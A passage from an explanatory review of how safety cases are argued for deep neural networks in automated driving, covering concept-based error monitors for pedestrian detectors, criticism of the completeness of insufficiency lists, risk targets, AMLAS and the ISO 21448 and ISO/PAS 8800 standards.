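A long fleet record is probably best treated as evidence about a company's development process. If many successive versions have driven safely, that is some reason to trust the next one, although it still needs its own tests. Best practice is therefore stronger evidence than it was in 2020, at least for Waymo, but no single kind of evidence is yet enough on its own.

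### Looking for evidence inside the network

Driving records and ordinary tests provide little evidence of whether a DNN meets the goal of applying correct logic. Schwalbe et al. (2020) suggested inspecting that logic with heatmaps, which show the image regions that influenced a result, and with rule extraction, though few extraction methods could handle modern networks. Two later projects tried to supply better evidence.

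Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, tested whether detectors follow the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. They used concept analysis, which finds where a DNN represents a human concept. They attached small models to one layer of a finished detector and trained them, without changing the detector, to mark eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles in the image.

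The monitor then compares these marks with the detector's output at each pixel, using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If *a* is the confidence that a pixel shows a body part and *b* the confidence that it belongs to a person, one version of the rule has the truth value 1 − *a* + *ab*. If *a* is 0.9 for an arm and *b* is 0.2, the truth value is 0.28. The alarm value is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, which suggests that the detector has missed a person even though it registered their arm internally.

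The researchers applied the monitor to two existing detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They counted an image as faulty if the detector missed at least half the pixels in any 33-by-33 window. For EfficientDet, the monitor could find at least 98% of the faulty images, with 60% of its alarms correct. With a stricter threshold, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but the monitor found only about a tenth of the faulty images.

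The first of these results is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers also report F10, a score that penalises overlooked faults far more than false alarms. For EfficientDet, the best F10 was 0.993 in all six versions of the monitor, as we would expect if each version scored best by raising an alarm on every image. When a share *p* of the images is faulty, a constant alarm scores 101*p*/(100*p* + 1), so a score of 0.993 corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.58. For Mask R-CNN, the score of 0.975 corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.28, close to the 27.7% of faulty images stated in the paper. A constant alarm on EfficientDet would therefore probably have reached a precision of 0.58, hardly worse than the monitor's 0.60.

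The monitor did better at locating errors within an image. For both detectors, a missed pixel had a higher alarm value than another pixel about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The monitor also helped the researchers find patterns in the errors. In the images with the most suspicious values, EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and Mask R-CNN seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. A developer can act on such findings, for example by adding suitable training images.

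Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the concept models and the rules, and that a broken rule does not always mean an error. They also warn that assumptions about anatomy could make the safety guarantees unfair. The formula also limits the monitor to catching contradictions within the network. If the network detects neither the body parts nor the person, *a* is close to zero, the rule counts as satisfied and the monitor raises no alarm.

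Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, built the concepts into the detector from the start. During training, the network learns one reference vector each for head, torso, arm and leg. It identifies body parts by how close its internal representation of a pixel is to each vector. Training pulls representations of the same part together and pushes those of the background away. Feifel then used synthetic street scenes to compare this detector with a similar one without these vectors. The figures below are for clearly visible pedestrians in the foreground. MDLA and HRNet are alternative designs for the part of the network that extracts image features.

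| Measure | Without concept vectors | With concept vectors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average miss rate, MDLA | 2.71% | 2.44% |
| Average miss rate, HRNet | 3.24% | 3.38% |
| Miss rate at 0.1 ghost detections per image | 2.26% | 2.06% |
| Miss rate at 1 false positive of any kind per image | 1.73% | 1.92% |
| Separation of concepts (from −1 to 1) | −0.19 | 0.91 |

The concept vectors had little effect on detection, but they made the body parts much better separated inside the network. Feifel treats this separation as verifiable evidence for a safety case. It shows that training produced the intended structure, but not that the network uses that structure to find pedestrians, since the body parts are an additional output that simple rules combine with the predicted boxes afterwards.

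The concepts helped more when Feifel moved from synthetic to real images. Without any training on real scenes, the network with concepts had an average miss rate of 9.98%, while the comparison network had 11.74%. Further training on unlabelled real images reduced the 9.98% to 3.09%. The comparison network reached 0.24% when trained on labelled real images, so anyone relying on synthetic data for a safety case would still have to explain a large gap.

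## How the paper was cited, criticised and built upon

In May 2026, Crossref, a registry in which publishers record articles and their reference lists, showed 21 works citing the paper. The true number is higher, because Crossref counts a citation only if the citing work's publisher has deposited its references there, which excludes many theses, preprints and workshop papers. The most detailed criticism of the paper, for example, appeared in the CEUR workshop proceedings, whose papers normally have no Crossref entry. Even allowing for these omissions, 21 citations in almost six years suggest a specialist readership.

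Later researchers have mostly cited the paper for how DNNs fail or as one example of how to structure a safety argument. Abrecht and colleagues summarise its four insufficiencies and its two branches of evidence, and distinguish its focus on the structure of an argument from their own description of the problems. A 2022 book chapter from KI Absicherung cites it for the weaknesses of DNNs, alongside the lists by Sämann's and Willers's groups. Neither work fills in the template for a real system. Both come from people close to the original authors. Shervin Raafatnia co-wrote the 2020 paper and the one by Abrecht's group, and one of the chapter's authors had earlier written with Sämann.

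### Two objections from Fraunhofer IESE

The main criticism came from five researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute in Kaiserslautern, none of whom had co-written the paper. In 2021, they reviewed the published ways of arguing that an AI component is safe. They saw value in starting from known weaknesses, because arguments that start from general safety requirements give little guidance on problems specific to AI, but they had two objections.

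A manufacturer's list of insufficiencies is most likely incomplete, and with an incomplete list the manufacturer cannot claim to have dealt with them all. In a GSN tree, every sub-goal could then be true while the goal above them is false. A network might do well in all the listed kinds of weather and withstand all the listed perturbations, yet fail to detect people in wheelchairs because nobody put wheelchairs on the list.

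The other objection is that, for most measurements of a DNN, it is unknown what value would support the claim that the car is safe. Neuron coverage, for instance, measures how many of a network's neurons become active at least once during testing. If a tester adds images until coverage rises from 80% to 95%, the tests have probably become more varied, but no experience or data shows whether 95% is enough for a braking function, or how many pedestrians a network with that coverage will miss.

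The IESE group directed these objections at a whole family of proposals, and added that nobody had yet worked through such a pattern for a concrete use case, from the top claim down to the evidence. Schwalbe et al. had already conceded part of this. They wrote of covering the *known* insufficiencies, and left it to later research to find out how much each method reduces the risk. But a manufacturer eventually has to claim that the car is safe, which is a stronger claim than having dealt with the known problems.

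### A risk target and a duty to keep improving

The IESE researchers thought both difficulties had the same cause. Safety arguments seldom state which criterion of acceptable risk they rely on, or they mix several. The group therefore split the argument near the top:

- Goal: the AI component is sufficiently safe
  - Goal: it meets a quantitative safety target, with a stated confidence
  - Goal: the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (often shortened to ALARP)

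Doing everything practicable may not make a system safe enough. The group gives the example of a traffic sign recogniser that gets one in 200 stop signs wrong. Perhaps nobody can do better at reasonable cost, but a car that relied on it would regularly ignore other people's right of way. A manufacturer that only has to meet a target has no reason to make further cheap improvements once it has met it. Under the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) goal, it must make them, and do more as the technology advances.

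Their use case is a driverless vehicle that carries goods around a factory and has to recognise when a person is giving way to it. The target is for it to wrongly detect this signal in at most one of *N* cases. The group does not choose *N*, which could come from a comparison with human drivers or from a rule that the machine must not add noticeably to people's existing risk of death.

The group counts only tests on fresh data as evidence for the target. Careful design and training count towards the ALARP goal, for which it sets no fixed thresholds. Under this approach, developers continue with a measure as long as it brings a reasonable improvement for its cost, so they don't need to know which level of neuron coverage is safe.

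The target can be very demanding. In their example, the researchers allow a 0.0001 chance of wrongly confirming that a component meets it. If *N* were 10,000, this would require about 92,000 independent tests without an error, compared with 30,000 for 95% confidence. A component that only just met the target would almost certainly fail such a test. To have an even chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 133,000. It would need a smaller margin if the test were longer and tolerated a few errors.

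This proposal deals with the threshold objection fairly well because it replaces many numbers that do not refer directly to risk with one that does. However, the group leaves out the necessary step of deriving that number for the component from the risk of the whole vehicle.

It does less about completeness. The researchers argue that their account is complete because it covers every phase of development, from specification to operation, but measures could still be missing within a phase. If the validation images show no rain, for example, developers may see progress level off and stop while the network still fails in rain. The final test would reveal this only if its images included rain, so the team needs a list of relevant attributes to make sure they do. Schwalbe et al. placed this kind of argument under their performance goal, so the two proposals work better together than either does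 alone.

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) uses logic to address the gap between measurement and goal. It adds a processing step after a detector that draws boxes around objects, and argues in GSN that this step is sufficient for the safety goal. It concludes that a figure for overall safety is valid only if the goal follows logically from the low-level claims. Suppose, for example, that the added step enlarges every box by 10% so that it contains the whole pedestrian. This is enough only if the original box was off by no more than that. Unless this has been shown, being 99% sure that the enlargement works correctly is little evidence that the box contains the whole pedestrian.

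### Do complete categories give a complete list?

In a 2022 thesis, Schwalbe presented the categories of DNN insufficiency as more systematic than the safety concerns of Willers's group, which Schwalbe described as a collection of experience without an argument that it was complete. In theory, the categories cover every case, because the difference that triggers a failure is either semantic or not, and a semantic difference is either simple or follows a logical rule. Schwalbe suggested that such a scheme, together with a thorough reading of the literature, can support confidence that nothing is missing.

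That is a decent argument that the *categories* are complete, at least for wrong detections, but it does not show that engineers have found every failure within them. For example, missing a person on an electric scooter fits among the simple failures, but engineers who have not thought of scooters will not test for it.

Later changes to the list of safety concerns support the IESE group's doubts. After feedback from engineers, Abrecht and colleagues replaced the original nine concerns with fourteen, mostly by splitting existing ones. The concern that training data do not represent the real world, for example, became four: the impossibility of fully specifying the environment, gaps in coverage, biases, and a mismatch between the domain of the data and the domain of use. But two of the fourteen were new. One covers peculiarities of model building, such as an unsuitable loss function (the quantity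 that training minimises). The other covers mismatches between what people intended, what they specified and what the network learned. Since experts were still adding concerns three years later, the list can probably be extended again.

Looking at results can reveal items that nobody had listed beforehand. The 2022 chapter from KI Absicherung describes a tool that plots each pedestrian's size in the image against how well the network located them. Larger pedestrians were generally easier to detect, but some large ones had poor scores. An analyst who selected these points and opened the images found that some of the "pedestrians" were riding bicycles. This suggests that the network may have trouble locating cyclists, but the team would have to test that hypothesis on more images.

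A manufacturer can also try to estimate how often failures missing from the list occur. Suppose engineers have dealt with every failure they know of, then test the network on 3,000 independent scenes drawn at random from the intended streets and find no unlisted failures. They can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such scenes contain an unlisted failure. This estimate holds only until the streets change. It supports the claim that the known failures are under control and the unknown ones are rare, even if the list is incomplete. That may be enough, since a safety case need not exclude all risk.

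### AMLAS and the order of development

AMLAS, a guide that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, instead organises the argument by stage of development. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the machine learning component, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage comes with a GSN pattern and a list of what the team has to produce.

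AMLAS begins with the system, so a team using it has to work out what the braking function requires of its network before collecting any images. The 2020 template leaves this upper part of the argument to its users. AMLAS also extends the argument to deployment. However, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, call AMLAS generic because it does not presuppose particular shortcomings of AI. Schwalbe's thesis contains a similar criticism, that AMLAS breaks down requirements for a DNN without first deriving them systematically.

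For the network that detects pedestrians under traffic lights, a team could carefully complete all six AMLAS stages without ever asking what the network relies on. The logic goal in the 2020 paper covers that question directly, but doesn't specify who should ask it or when. A practical safety case could use the AMLAS stages as its schedule and the DNN insufficiencies as a checklist when setting requirements and verifying the model.

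### What KI Absicherung made of the problem

The 2022 chapter, which shows how the project's approach developed, begins with a safety contract that sets out the network's guarantees and its assumptions about the rest of the car. "Detect a pedestrian on the road" is too vague for a contract, so engineers have to specify who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, and with how much of the body hidden. In the chapter's example, the assumptions are that the quality of the camera signal is known and that a later component compares the network's detections with radar and lidar.

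The contract also needs a numerical criterion. One suggestion is that 95% of inputs lead to a correct detection with a confidence above a set level, such as 70%, and that the remaining errors are spread evenly over all scenarios. The second condition is included because a good average can hide poor results in one scenario, such as rain. The 95% is illustrative, and whether it is enough depends on how many of the remaining errors the other components catch. If they catch 99%, 1 input in 2,000 still leads to an uncaught error, and if they catch 90%, 1 in 200 does.

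The chapter sorts evidence into four categories: measured failure rates, tests for specific insufficiencies, controls at design time, and controls during operation. These correspond closely to the families in the 2020 paper, with V&V split in two. The split is useful because the tests for insufficiencies show how far to trust the measured failure rates beyond the tested images. However, the chapter cites Schwalbe et al. for the insufficiencies, not for this scheme. It bases the underlying causal model on older work on dependable systems, so the similarity may just reflect how safety engineers usually think.

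The chapter also describes how to find out how much each measure helps, a task the 2020 paper had postponed. A developer proposes a measure against an insufficiency, a test engineer designs an experiment to test it, a data engineer checks that there are enough suitable images, and a safety engineer decides whether the result can serve as evidence. If the measure fails, the team combines it with others or picks a new one. This procedure is a sensible response to the threshold objection but does not provide a general answer, and the chapter treats the acceptable level of remaining risk as an open problem for society and the law.

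According to Abrecht and colleagues, the project used safety concerns to structure its safety argument and develop countermeasures. Two of these researchers had helped devise those concerns, so they are not neutral, but they cite a separate paper by Mock and others that also argues from safety concerns. The three kinds of generalisation failure from the 2020 paper therefore do not seem to have become the project's common framework.

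### From safety concerns to requirements

Abrecht and colleagues sort their fourteen concerns by origin: the open world, the data, the DNN itself, and its analysis and evaluation. This makes it easier to assign each concern to the right team. It also separates problems that any automated driving component would have, such as a changing world, from those that come with deep learning. They deliberately leave out solutions, because a list of problems can carry over between projects, while a countermeasure usually depends on the particular system.

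Schnitzer and colleagues add the missing steps between a concern and the evidence. They start with a list of concerns, break each one down into goals for the specific system, and give every goal at least one "verifiable requirement", a statement that the evidence can show to be true or false. They demonstrate this on a driverless regional train whose DNN marks the track in a camera image.

One requirement addresses the concern about inaccurate labels by comparing two copies of the network, one trained on accurate labels and the other on deliberately faulty ones. Their performance on the same correctly labelled test images must not differ by more than a limit ε. For robustness, performance must reach a minimum under every listed condition, such as sensor noise or bad weather. The requirements do not include protection against adversarial attacks, because such an attack on the train is very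 unlikely according to the project's risk analysis. A team with knowledge of safety, AI and railways must approve the reasons for this omission. A car maker might well decide differently, but an assessor could see what was left out and why.

The limits in these requirements are symbols without values, like the IESE group's *N*. The method gives the limits a clear place in the safety argument but does not solve the problem of setting them, which it leaves to experts. For example, if the first network scores 0.90 for overlap with the true track and the second scores 0.86, the requirement holds with an ε of 0.05 and fails with an ε of 0.03. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed limit for one component can create false confidence, and they acknowledge that their method does not estimate the probability of harm.

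They break robustness down into attacks and natural disturbances, much as Schwalbe et al. did, but they do not cite the 2020 paper. They build on work by Willers's group and on the 2022 chapter, so any influence from the paper would have to be indirect.

### What the standards say now

ISO published the full SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. It describes a chain of events similar to the one Willers's group had described earlier, in which a triggering condition leads, through a functional insufficiency, to a wrong output and possibly a hazard. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a stop sign of a type the network has never seen. The car may fail to stop if the network does not recognise the sign, but if the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, the wrong output causes no hazard.

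The standard's term "functional insufficiency" is close in meaning to the paper's "DNN insufficiency", but applies to any technology. The 2019 draft already covered performance limitations, so the resemblance is not evidence that ISO drew on the paper. The standard deals with incomplete lists by requiring manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep watching for new risks once the cars are on the road. The paper's run-time mechanisms only partly overlap with these requirements, because they check for errors in a single car as it drives.

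ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, followed in 2024. Like the SOTIF text of 2019, it is a Publicly Available Specification, but it deals specifically with AI. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem et al., 2025) cites ISO/PAS 8800 in support of two ideas that are also in the 2020 paper. The first is that a manufacturer needs a coherent argument showing what each piece of evidence contributes, not just a collection of documents. The second is the distinction between arguing from properties of the product and arguing from the quality of the process that created it. Abrecht and colleagues say that safety concerns inspired the then forthcoming ISO/PAS 8800, but they don't say that the paper by Schwalbe et al. did.

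Neither document settles what the argument should look like. Loba and colleagues, of TU Braunschweig, the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD, still found no standard way to build a GSN argument for an automated vehicle. They derived ten requirements for such an argument from the literature and their own experience. Their top claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Below it, the product argument has one branch for the statistical record of the whole system and another for risk in individual scenarios. The goals about a DNN would fit under the second branch, where engineers show they have reduced the risk in known hazardous scenarios.

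They also ask for a "soundness argument", in which the team records how it tested its own reasoning. Its methods include independent reviews and a deliberate search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim in the tree might be false. One defeater would be that the list of attributes leaves out people on scooters. The completeness objection could then become a routine entry in the safety case, which the team would answer before the car goes on the road.
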